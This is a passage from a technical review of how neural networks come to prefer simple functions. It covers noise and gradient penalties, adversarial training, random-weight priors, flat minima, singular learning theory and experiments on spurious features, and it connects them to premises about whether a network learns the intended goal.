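(Bishop has an extra factor of ½ on the last term, which makes no difference to the result.) The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises slope. The third can be negative, so an algorithm that minimised this formula directly might lower it without limit.

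Bishop's main result is that the third term drops out at the minimum. If the network is flexible enough and there is plenty of data, the output with the lowest ordinary error is the average of the desired outputs at that input. Small noise moves the best output away from this average by an amount of order η². The average of y − t is then also of order η², which makes the third term of order η⁴. Individual errors can still be large, as long as they cancel on average. With many inputs and outputs, training with small noise therefore amounts to minimising

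training loss + η² · (sum of the squared derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, averaged over the training examples).

In a linear network the slopes are the weights, so the penalty is η² Σ w², which is ordinary weight decay. The approximation is exact here for any amount of noise.

For a classifier that outputs a probability y, Bishop's penalty is proportional to (∂y/∂x)² / (y(1 − y)). If the network computes y by applying a sigmoid to a logit a, this equals y(1 − y)(∂a/∂x)². The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99 or 0.01. The noise therefore penalises the slope of the logit most heavily near the boundary between the two classes.

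### A line, a wave and a staircase

Suppose the training data are the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both y = x and y = x + 0.5 sin(πx) pass through all of them, so the training loss doesn't favour either. The line has a slope of 1 everywhere. The curve has a slope of 1 + 0.5π cos(πx), whose mean square between −1 and 1 is 1 + π²/8, or about 2.23. A penalty on the mean squared slope therefore selects the line.

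In practice, training computes the penalty only at the training inputs, or near them if it uses noise. At the three points, the wave's mean squared slope is 2.42, so the line still has the lower penalty. But the function y = x − sin(2πx)/(2π) also passes through the three points. It is shaped like a staircase with a flat step at each point, so its penalty there is zero, lower than the line's. Noise wide enough to move the inputs off the steps would correct this, as would a larger dataset, which Bishop's derivation assumes.

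More data from the same interval would not help the network generalise beyond it. For example, y = x has the same outputs and slopes at every training input as a function that equals x up to 1.5 and stays at 1.5 for larger x. No penalty of this kind can distinguish the two, so some other bias determines which one the network learns.

Two rules that agree on every training input can still have different gradients at those inputs. In the mazes where every door is red, a network that detects redness responds to a slight change of colour, and one that detects doors responds to a slight change of shape. A gradient penalty favours the rule that can respond less to such changes. As with weight decay, this tends to be the rule that uses the feature with the larger amplitude.

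### Forecasting the German mark

In 1990, Weigend and colleagues compared input noise with weight elimination, their penalty that roughly counts the large weights. They trained a network to predict Tuesday's percentage change in the German mark against the dollar from exchange rates up to and including Monday. The network had 61 inputs: 45 past daily changes in the mark, Monday's changes in five currencies, and 11 trends and volatilities calculated from the same rates. It had five hidden units and two outputs, one for the size of the change and one for the probability of a rise.

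The training set contained 501 Mondays from May 1975 to December 1984. One test set had 87 Mondays from before that period, and the other had 128 from after it, up to May 1987. Networks without protection against overfitting performed very badly on the test sets almost from the start of training. With weight elimination, the forecasts explained between 2.5 and 4.0% of the variance, and their correlation with the actual changes was about 0.21 on both test sets. Control networks trained on shuffled or time-reversed series had no predictive power. The effect is small, and chance often produces correlations of around 0.1 in test sets of this size, so the result is believable but not overwhelming.

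For the comparison, they added independent noise to every input, with a standard deviation 1.5 times the signal's. Levels from 0.7 to 2.0 worked about as well. The noise also prevented overfitting, though they don't give a separate figure for the variance explained.

Weigend and colleagues interpret both methods as ways of shortening the network's description. Weight elimination leaves fewer weights to write down, and in this experiment only one or two hidden units survived. Noise keeps the weights but lets each one be written with fewer bits. If a weight w multiplies an input with noise ξ, its contribution already varies by wξ between presentations. The network has to work despite this variation, so rounding the weight slightly does little harm. They did not measure how precise the weights had to be.

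Noise of 1.5 times the signal is far too large for Bishop's approximation, since it makes up more than two thirds of the variance in each input. But the network trained with weight elimination was nearly linear, and a fully linear one did about as well. For linear networks, training with input noise is equivalent to weight decay at any noise level, and this much noise corresponds to λ = 2.25. If the noise-trained network was nearly linear too, the experiment in effect compared weight elimination with strong weight decay, and both worked.

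Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, later found close similarities between explicit penalties, training with noise, early stopping and choosing a smaller network. He recommended explicit penalties for most practical purposes.

### Penalising the gradient directly

Drucker and Le Cun (1991) had already introduced an explicit gradient penalty, which they called double backpropagation, in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating derivatives by working backwards through a network. In their method, one pass gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs, and a second pass shows how to change the weights to shrink those derivatives. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) explain in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* that the method is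 meant to keep a small change in an input pattern from changing the output.

One method penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a squared error, this gradient is proportional to (y − t)y′, where y is the network's output, t is the target and y′ is the derivative of y with respect to the input. The penalty therefore shrinks towards zero as the network fits an example. Jacobian regularisation instead penalises the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, so it keeps flattening the function even after the fit is perfect.

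The penalty was slow to calculate exactly, because this takes one backward pass for each output, and a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection has 1,000 outputs. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) used a faster estimate. They picked a random direction in the space of outputs, calculated the derivatives along it in a single pass, and scaled up the result, which is correct on average. Training then took about 1.3 times as long as usual on handwritten digits, and at most about twice as long in their other experiments.

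Networks were trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and tested on both new MNIST digits and digits from another collection, USPS. The methods compared included dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Method | Size of the Jacobian | Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Accuracy on USPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 98.9 | 80.4 |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2 | 83.3 |
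| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6 | 81.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0 | 81.3 |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1 | 85.7 |

Weight decay made the network seven times less sensitive, although it does not penalise sensitivity directly. The Jacobian penalty reduced sensitivity much further, and the network trained with it was the most robust to random noise and deliberate attacks. On the new collection, however, the Jacobian penalty alone gained only 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error, while weight decay gained 2.9. Low sensitivity to small changes was evidently not the main thing the network needed to read digits from another source. Adding the penalty to the other two methods may still have helped.

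Another way to save time is to penalise the derivatives of each layer separately. Hoffman and colleagues argue against this because it restricts the network more than necessary, and they cite reports of lower accuracy on clean data. *DREG* (2026) modifies the layer-wise approach by making the penalty on each weight matrix depend on how steeply the units respond at their current level of activity.

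### Geometric complexity

The same quantity can serve as a measurement on networks trained without any gradient penalty. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define the geometric complexity of a network on a dataset D as

(1/|D|) · Σ ‖∇ₓf(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the examples x in D, f(x) is the network's vector of logits, and ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² is the sum of its squared derivatives with respect to the inputs. It is zero for a constant function and equals the sum of the squared weights for a linear one.

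They claim that many common training choices lower this number, whether or not anyone intended them to. In their experiments on small image datasets, it fell with stronger weight decay, with a penalty on how far each layer can stretch its input, with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and with more noise in the training labels. Larger learning rates and smaller batches also lowered it, even without a penalty.

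Many networks use units that pass on positive values and block negative ones. Around any given input, such a network is a linear function whose slope is the product of its weight matrices, with the blocked units left out. Weight decay shrinks the matrices, which usually shrinks the slope and so makes the network less sensitive to its input.

As networks get wider, their test loss often rises and then falls again, an effect known as double descent. Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity also rose and fell, while the number of weights only grew. Test loss plotted against geometric complexity formed a rough U, so both too little and too much complexity were harmful.

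This is good evidence for premise 1, because many different sources of bias seem to favour functions that are simple by this one measure. It is much weaker evidence for premise 2. Dherin and colleagues point out that the measure depends on the data, and that a function can score low while changing abruptly where there are no training examples. Even within the range of the data, a low score is no guarantee. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites a result that functions with exponentially small Dirichlet energy, the continuous version of this measure, can still fit the training data exactly.

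### Training against the worst perturbation

Random noise tests how a network responds to input changes in an average direction, whereas an attacker would choose the worst direction. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often in a way people can't see, to make the network give a wrong answer. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change within a set limit ε and then trains the network on the altered input.

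An attacker can shift the output far more than random noise of the same size per pixel. Suppose an image has 784 pixels and the output has the same slope s with respect to each. Independent noise of size ε on every pixel typically shifts the output by 28εs, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts it by 784εs.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that for a linear model with weights θ, the worst squared error is

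(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)².

Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore another weight penalty, and the way ‖θ‖ measures the weights depends on what limits the attacker. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature carry the same signal at the same strength, and the model needs a total weight of 1 on that signal. The last two columns give the value of ‖θ‖:

| What the attacker's limit applies to | How ‖θ‖ measures the weights | Core feature only | Split equally |
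|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any one input (ℓ∞) | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) | Square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| Sum of absolute changes (ℓ1) | Largest absolute weight | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, a model that also uses the spurious feature is harder to attack, because the attacker has to spread a limited total change over more inputs. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every input by the full amount, so using both features doesn't help.

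Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with two core features and three imperfectly correlated spurious ones. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, the model relied more on the spurious features as ε grew. Under the ℓ∞ limit, it did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

### Small perturbations and natural shifts

The definition of this kind of robustness doesn't guarantee that it will carry over to new circumstances. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes changes within a small distance of the original input from natural shifts, such as a new background or a sketch in place of a photograph. A photograph of a gull in a forest differs from one of the same gull over the sea in most pixels, and by far more than any limit set on an attacker's changes.

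Moayeri and colleagues tested image classifiers on such shifts. They compared two ordinary networks with 20 adversarially trained ones, which used ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits at five strengths each. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so they divided each network's accuracy after a shift by its accuracy on ImageNet. For blur and noise, which leave objects in their usual surroundings, this ratio was about the same for all the networks. For ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in people's homes from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks.

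ObjectNet changes viewpoint as well as background, so two further tests isolated the background. The first used images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger accuracy gap between these two conditions than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. In the most strongly trained ℓ2 version of one network, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% in the ordinary version.

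The second test used Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training pictures show water birds over water or land birds over land. The researchers kept each network's features and trained only a new final layer. Accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match fell further for all the ℓ2 networks and 60% of the ℓ∞ networks than for their ordinary counterparts.

A last experiment used training images tinted so that colour partly predicted the class. The resulting networks withstood attacks better as long as the test images kept the same tint. A spurious feature can thus help against small perturbations, in which case a penalty on sensitivity does not push training to remove it.

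Other results are more favourable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training helped on bird recordings, and cites earlier experiments in which it helped under several kinds of shift, including changes in correlations.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible reconciliation. They studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how reliable the spurious feature was and how well each feature separated the two classes, measured by the distance between the classes relative to the spread within them. To simplify the mathematics, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second on the perturbed data. Ordinary adversarial training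 gave matching results in their simulations.

Adversarial training with small ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced test data when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was strong, it still helped if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, but reduced accuracy if the spurious feature was easier. Training with ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently help. Wang and colleagues say that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer could not easily use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training would help.

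The unfavourable case, spurious correlations, also matters in practice. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that spurious correlations were significantly harder for image classifiers than other kinds of shift, even several of them combined.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes changing what the attacker may do. A generative model first learns a natural kind of variation, such as a change in photographic conditions, and training then uses the worst case within that variation. The work reports better accuracy even on variation stronger than the training data contained. But developers have to choose which kinds of variation to model, and a simplicity bias was originally attractive because they would not need to know in advance what might change.

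## Preference for simple functions without an explicit penalty

Networks also generalise without a penalty on their weights or their sensitivity to the input. Prieto and colleagues' networks learned the general rule for modular addition without one. Experiments from 2017 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had already shown that good test accuracy does not require the usual regularisation. The same networks could memorise random labels in not much more time than they took to learn the real ones, but with real labels they learned something more general. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for the source of this bias in untrained networks with random weights.

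### Networks with random weights

The main example in Valle Pérez and colleagues' work is a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output. The inputs and output are each 0 or 1. The hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), a common kind that outputs zero when its input is negative. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs to the network, so a string of 128 outputs fully describes the function it computes. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can produce almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

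Some functions appeared repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost never happen if every function were equally likely. The counts fitted a simple formula in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(128 ln 2 · r). By this formula, about 1.1% of all weight settings produce the most common function, and the rarest function is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for a string of answers that keeps repeating earlier patterns. Common functions also tended to have short logical formulas and low sensitivity to changes in the input. This bias changed little with the distribution of the random weights. A convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed a similar bias.

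The theory behind the experiment gives an upper limit on the probability of a function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f) estimates the length of the shortest program for f, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of K(f) halves the limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove an architecture is biased, only that any bias will take this form. Since the formula is an upper limit, a very common function must be simple, but a simple function can still be rare.

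### Separating the prior from the data

Simple functions could be common before training without being the reason why trained networks generalise. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias and kept the data the same. They describe training by Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

S is the training set, and the prior P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f. P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The data therefore rule out some functions, and the prior determines the relative probabilities of the rest. If a proxy goal and the intended goal both fit all the training data, which is more likely depends only on the prior.

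Mingard and colleagues used the same 128 inputs, but with ten layers and a different activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output). They chose tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, because the spread of the random starting weights then controls the strength of the bias. The bias is about as strong as in a ReLU network when the weights have a standard deviation of 1. It is weaker at a standard deviation of 8, where the network is chaotic, meaning that two nearly identical inputs can give unrelated outputs after enough layers.

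They trained both versions on 64 of the inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training answers, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the chaotic one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

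The chaotic network still had a huge simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), their combined probability is proportional to

2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and random weights produce functions of every level of complexity about equally often. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this in the network with the stronger bias. At α = 0.9, functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity near zero, although each one is much rarer.

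They also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its probability under random weights by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε gets all m random examples right. The predictions were close to the results of training, although the calculation doesn't model gradient descent. In larger networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs, widening the spread of the starting weights also increased the test error.

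No bias can help with every target, and these networks do badly on some targets that have very short descriptions. One example is the parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The preprint of the same paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), reports that a trained network can do worse than chance on it. Flipping any one bit of the input reverses the right answer, so a network that gives similar inputs similar answers will tend to be wrong. The built-in preference is therefore not simply for functions that a person can describe briefly.

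### Solutions that leave weights free

P(f) is also a volume, the share of all weight settings that produce f, weighted by how likely each setting is. A solution that leaves many weights free has a larger volume. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each with 256 possible values. A solution that needs exact values for ten of them and allows any values for the rest occupies 2⁻⁸⁰ of the possible settings. One that needs exact values for twenty occupies 2⁻¹⁶⁰, so a random search would find it about 10²⁴ times less often. Gradient descent starts from a random point but does not search at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues still expect differences this large to affect where it ends up.

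Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, had linked free weights to simplicity two decades earlier. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays low and almost constant. They measure it by a box around the solution. If the weight w_i can move by Δ_i in either direction without noticeably changing the outputs, the number of bits needed to write down all the weights is, up to a constant,

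−Σ log₂ Δ_i.

Recording a weight between −1 and 1 takes about 3 bits to within 0.1 and about 10 bits to within 0.001. A flat minimum has a short description because small changes to its weights barely affect the loss, so they can be recorded less precisely.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this measure of flatness into an explicit penalty. In one test, networks with 20 hidden units learned from 200 noisy examples whether a point lay to the right of a line. The noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten networks trained without the penalty exceeded this minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained with it exceeded the minimum by at most 0.25 points. The penalty left only one hidden unit in use, with a weight of 30 or −30. Under weight decay, the penalty for that weight would have been its square, 900. The flatness penalty allows so large a weight because the unit's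 output levels off for large inputs, so at most points the weight's exact size hardly affects the output.

Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that flatness at a single point is an unreliable measure, because rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum sharp. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but an error of 0.1 in an outgoing weight then changes the output ten times as much. The total volume of a function avoids this problem because it includes both settings of the weights.

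### Singular learning theory

Often, weights can change without altering the network's function only if several change together. A box with sides along the individual weights measures the volume of such settings poorly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume in a way that covers these cases. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that ordinary statistical theory assumes that different parameters always give different models, and that any tiny change in the parameters changes the model. Neural networks violate both assumptions whenever their weights can change without altering the function.

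Let V(ε) be the share of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^c, and the exponent c is the learning coefficient. Take two weights between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.0001:

| Loss | What it requires | Share of weight space | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Both weights near zero | 0.008% | 1 |
| w₁² | w₁ near zero, w₂ free | 1% | ½ |
| (w₁w₂)² | Product near zero | 5.6% | ½ |

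The last loss arises when a signal passes through two weights in a row. Its good solutions form a cross, because either weight can vary as long as the other is near zero. The region of low loss is widest at the centre of the cross, which is known in the theory as a singularity.

Now take an ideal Bayesian learner, which weights every setting by how well it explains n examples. When n is large, the learner ranks regions of weight space by roughly

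n · L + c · ln n,

where L is the average loss in the region, and prefers the lowest total. If two regions fit equally well and have learning coefficients of 50 and 60, then with 10,000 examples the region with the lower coefficient is about 10⁴⁰ times as probable. A region with a higher coefficient can still win if it fits better and there is enough data, as in the two-part code. When no weights are free, c is half the number of weights.

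*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post, disputes that the theory explains generalisation in neural networks. A low learning coefficient means that many weight settings give nearly the same loss, but that alone is no reason to expect good answers on new inputs. To explain generalisation, the theory would also need an account of which functions have low coefficients.

### Unused code

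A thought experiment about computer programs shows how simple functions can be favoured without an explicit penalty. Suppose every program is exactly 10,000 bits long, and the computer ignores everything after an end marker. If a function needs 1,000 bits, the other 9,000 can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs compute it. If a function needs 2,000 bits, only 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs do. A random program is therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to compute the first function as the second. In a neural network, the weights that can change without affecting the function correspond to the ignored bits.

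*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a forum discussion, asks how the effect of unused code relates to the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's probability with each extra bit of length. One reply objects that anyone can add unused code to a long program as easily as to a short one, so this padding gives short programs no advantage. That is right when programs can have any length. A program that is 1,000 bits shorter is still 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, but only because the prior penalises length directly. Padding does give short programs an advantage when the total length is fixed, as the number of weights in a network is.

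Another reply is that a function might also count as simple because many different programs compute it. In a general-purpose programming language, the number of programs can't make much difference, because a theorem shows that their combined probability is at most a constant times the probability of the shortest one. But a network of fixed size is not a general-purpose language, so a function could occupy a large volume of parameter space without having a short description.

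### What is proved and what is conjectured

The upper limit on P(f) and the ranking of regions in singular learning theory are both theorems, the first under some conditions on the architecture and the second for an ideal Bayesian learner with unlimited data. The preprint by Mingard and colleagues gives some stronger results for particular architectures. In a perceptron (a single unit) with random weights and no threshold, every possible number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely. Functions that nearly always give the same output are therefore much more common than they would be if all functions were equally likely. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, this preference gets stronger with each layer. In tanh networks, it disappears as width, depth and the size of the weights all go to infinity.

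It is still a conjecture that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested it on their small network, using two variants of gradient descent because the plain version did not reach zero training error. Each function's probability under training was close to its probability under random sampling, with some scatter. Mingard and colleagues cite a later comparison that found approximate agreement for several architectures and datasets. They also point to Gaussian processes, statistical models equivalent to infinitely wide random networks. These make predictions without gradient descent and generalise nearly as well as trained networks on standard tasks.

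This is good evidence that architecture accounts for much of the bias in small classifiers, but training may also contribute. For example, changing the batch size can alter test accuracy by up to five percentage points. Mingard and colleagues think that training probably adds useful biases of its own, and that much of the progress in large models comes from these biases.

### Activation functions

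If the simplicity bias comes from the architecture, changing the architecture should change the bias. Earlier work identified ReLUs as the component critical to this bias in typical networks, so in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm to design a new activation function for each task. The function is a chain of straight segments through about 50 adjustable points, so it can be smooth, jagged or wavy. An inner loop trains a network from new random weights with the function held fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the function to lower the network's error on held-out examples.

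For image classification, the new functions brought almost no improvement. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smooth version of the ReLU already in wide use. When it started from zero, it found wave-like functions that did about as well.

The results were different when Teney and colleagues trained networks on the same images to output the class as a number, so that a picture of a seven should produce the value 7. The new activation functions gave clearly better accuracy, and more complex networks were more accurate. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap. A small change in a spreadsheet entry, such as the day of the week, can require an abrupt change in the answer, and ReLU networks are slow to learn such jumps. In some grokking tasks, the new functions removed the delay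 before generalisation.

Teney and colleagues measure complexity by total variation, the sum of every rise and fall in the output along a straight line from one training example to another. Greater complexity does not explain all the gains. On one image dataset, networks of equal complexity reached different accuracies depending on their activation function, so the search had also changed some other bias. But the experiments show that the strength of the simplicity bias is a design choice, and that the usual choice suits image classification better than many other tasks.

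### Simplicity by frequency

Total variation can't distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs, as Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) point out in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. Between 0 and 1, the straight line 10x has a total variation of 10, while sin(4πx), which completes two full waves, has only 8.

Chang and colleagues measure simplicity by frequency, where low frequencies in an image are gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies are fine detail. They take two images from different classes, blend only one band of frequencies from the second image into the first, and record how much the network's output changes. The ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity is their measure of simplicity bias.

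They applied it to versions of CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions. In one version, they replaced the ReLUs with progressively smoother functions and fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity to low frequencies barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22, while sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33. The ratio of low- to high-frequency sensitivity therefore rose from 1.59 to 2.42, but total variation stayed at 0.31 or 0.32 and did not reflect the change. In a larger version of the model, the ratio dipped once before rising, although Chang and colleagues describe the trend as consistent.

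Models with a stronger simplicity bias by this measure did better on out-of-distribution tasks, including one with photographs from wildlife cameras. They also held up better against adversarial examples designed using a different model, but models with a weaker bias better withstood attacks designed against them directly. Moayeri and colleagues had found that there can be a trade-off between resistance to attack and performance under natural shifts. The results for simplicity bias are correlations across modified versions of a few models, and smoother activation functions may have effects other than strengthening that bias.

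### Comparing the measures

Carlsmith, a philosopher who has examined the arguments for expecting deceptively aligned models, says discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" about which notion they mean. Some of the notions are closely related. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a link between weight size and description length for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with fixed-precision weights. The smallest total weight size such a network needs to compute a function is asymptotically equivalent to K/log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the function. Fixed precision rules out cases like Abudy's book stored in one weight. But the result concerns the smallest network for each function as functions become very complex, so the two measures can still rank two particular networks differently.

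| Measure | What it counts as simple | A case where it disagrees with another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Small weights | The network of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with one weight of 30 is costly by norm but simple by volume. |
| Weight count | Few non-zero weights | One weight with a book in its digits is simple by count but has a very long description. |
| Smoothness | Output that changes little when the input changes | The line 10x is less smooth than two gentle waves by total variation, but simpler by frequency. |
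| Frequency | Response to gradual patterns more than to fine detail | Parity has a very short description, but its answer changes with every input, the highest frequency possible. |
| Description length | A short program or code | The perfect network for equal numbers of a's and b's has a shorter description than the trained one, but much larger weights. |
| Volume | Many weight settings that give the same function | If only the sum of two weights matters, using one or both gives the same function and so the same volume, but a different weight count. |

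Premise 1 is therefore a different claim under each measure, and evidence for one version does not automatically support the others. An argument for the intended goal has to use the same measure in premises 1 and 2.

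## When the simplest feature that fits is the wrong one

Classifiers are the easiest place to test premise 2, the claim that the intended solution is simpler than the ones that fail out of distribution. An experimenter can build training data in which either of two known features is enough to predict the label, then test the model on data where only one of them still is, to see which one the model was using.

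### Two features that both give the label

Take a linear model with two inputs and a label y that is either 1 or −1. The intended feature equals y and the spurious feature equals 2y, so both give the label in every training example, but the spurious one is twice as large. With weights w₁ and w₂, the output is y(w₁ + 2w₂), and the model fits the data perfectly whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, so a penalty determines which pair training reaches. The last column gives the output for an example with label 1 when the spurious feature has flipped its sign:

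| Penalty | w₁ (intended) | w₂ (spurious) | Output after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Squared input gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Absolute weights | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

All three outputs have the wrong sign. The squared penalty and the gradient penalty give the same result because the slopes of a linear model are its weights. Under the absolute penalty, an output of 1 requires a penalty of 1 through the intended feature but only 0.5 through the spurious one, so the whole output comes from the spurious one. The weights (1, 0) would still give the correct sign after the flip, but their squared penalty is 1, compared with 0.2 for the solution in the table.

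Now swap the sizes, so that the intended feature equals 2y and the spurious one equals y. The squared penalty then gives the intended feature a weight of 0.4 and the spurious one 0.2, and the output after the flip is 0.6. The absolute penalty ignores the spurious feature altogether, and the output stays at 1. In general, if the intended feature has size a and the spurious one size b, the output after the flip under the squared penalty is

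(a² − b²) / (a² + b²),

which has the right sign only if a is greater than b. A change of units is enough to reverse the result, since recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes that feature a hundred times larger. Rescaling all the inputs to the same size, a common precaution, gives an output of exactly 0 after the flip. These penalties favour the cheaper feature, whatever the designer intended.

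*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a similar reversal in neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits with an added pixel that also predicted the label. The experiments compared SGD, the standard form of gradient descent on small batches of examples, with Muon, a newer algorithm that learned both features at about the same time. In the test images, only the digit gave the right label. When the training pixel was faint, SGD did better because the digit was the dominant feature and SGD concentrated on it. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better.

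### Networks that ignored the harder feature

Under the squared penalty, the intended feature still contributed a fifth of the output, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that a network can ignore a harder feature completely. Much of the later research on the problem starts from their experiments.

They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes. If all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in five stripes, the boundary needs four cuts. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a simple boundary based on colour classifies every animal correctly except the polar bears. Shape works for nearly all the animals but needs a more complicated boundary.

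Shah and colleagues' artificial data had 50 input features, any one of which determined the label. One feature needed only a single cut to separate the classes, and the other 49 each had five or seven stripes. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 striped features at once had no visible effect, even on how confident the predictions were. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the striped ones, so the striped features were not too hard to learn.

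The same thing happened with images that combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

None of the usual remedies worked:

- A squared weight penalty of up to 0.01 and dropout of up to 10% made no difference, and neither did other optimisers or activation functions.
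- Averaging several independently trained networks did not help when the data had one simplest feature, because they had all learned that one.
- Adversarial training on the combined images raised accuracy under attack from about zero to at least 98%, but the networks still ignored the photographs.

This is surprising if simplicity means low sensitivity to the input. A classifier that combined all 50 features would be much harder to attack, because an attacker would have to change many inputs at once. In these experiments, the networks favoured simple boundaries at the expense of robustness. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, gradient descent can rely almost entirely on a simple feature even when a three-stripe feature separates the classes by a much wider gap.

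They then made the simple feature less reliable. In 10% of the examples, its value fell in a middle band that did not indicate the label, so this feature alone could give at most 95% accuracy. Each of the 49 striped features still determined the label perfectly. Networks of six sizes, trained on 40,000 examples, continued to use only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning the stripes. Trying 180 combinations of training settings did not solve the problem. Simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even on new examples from the training distribution.

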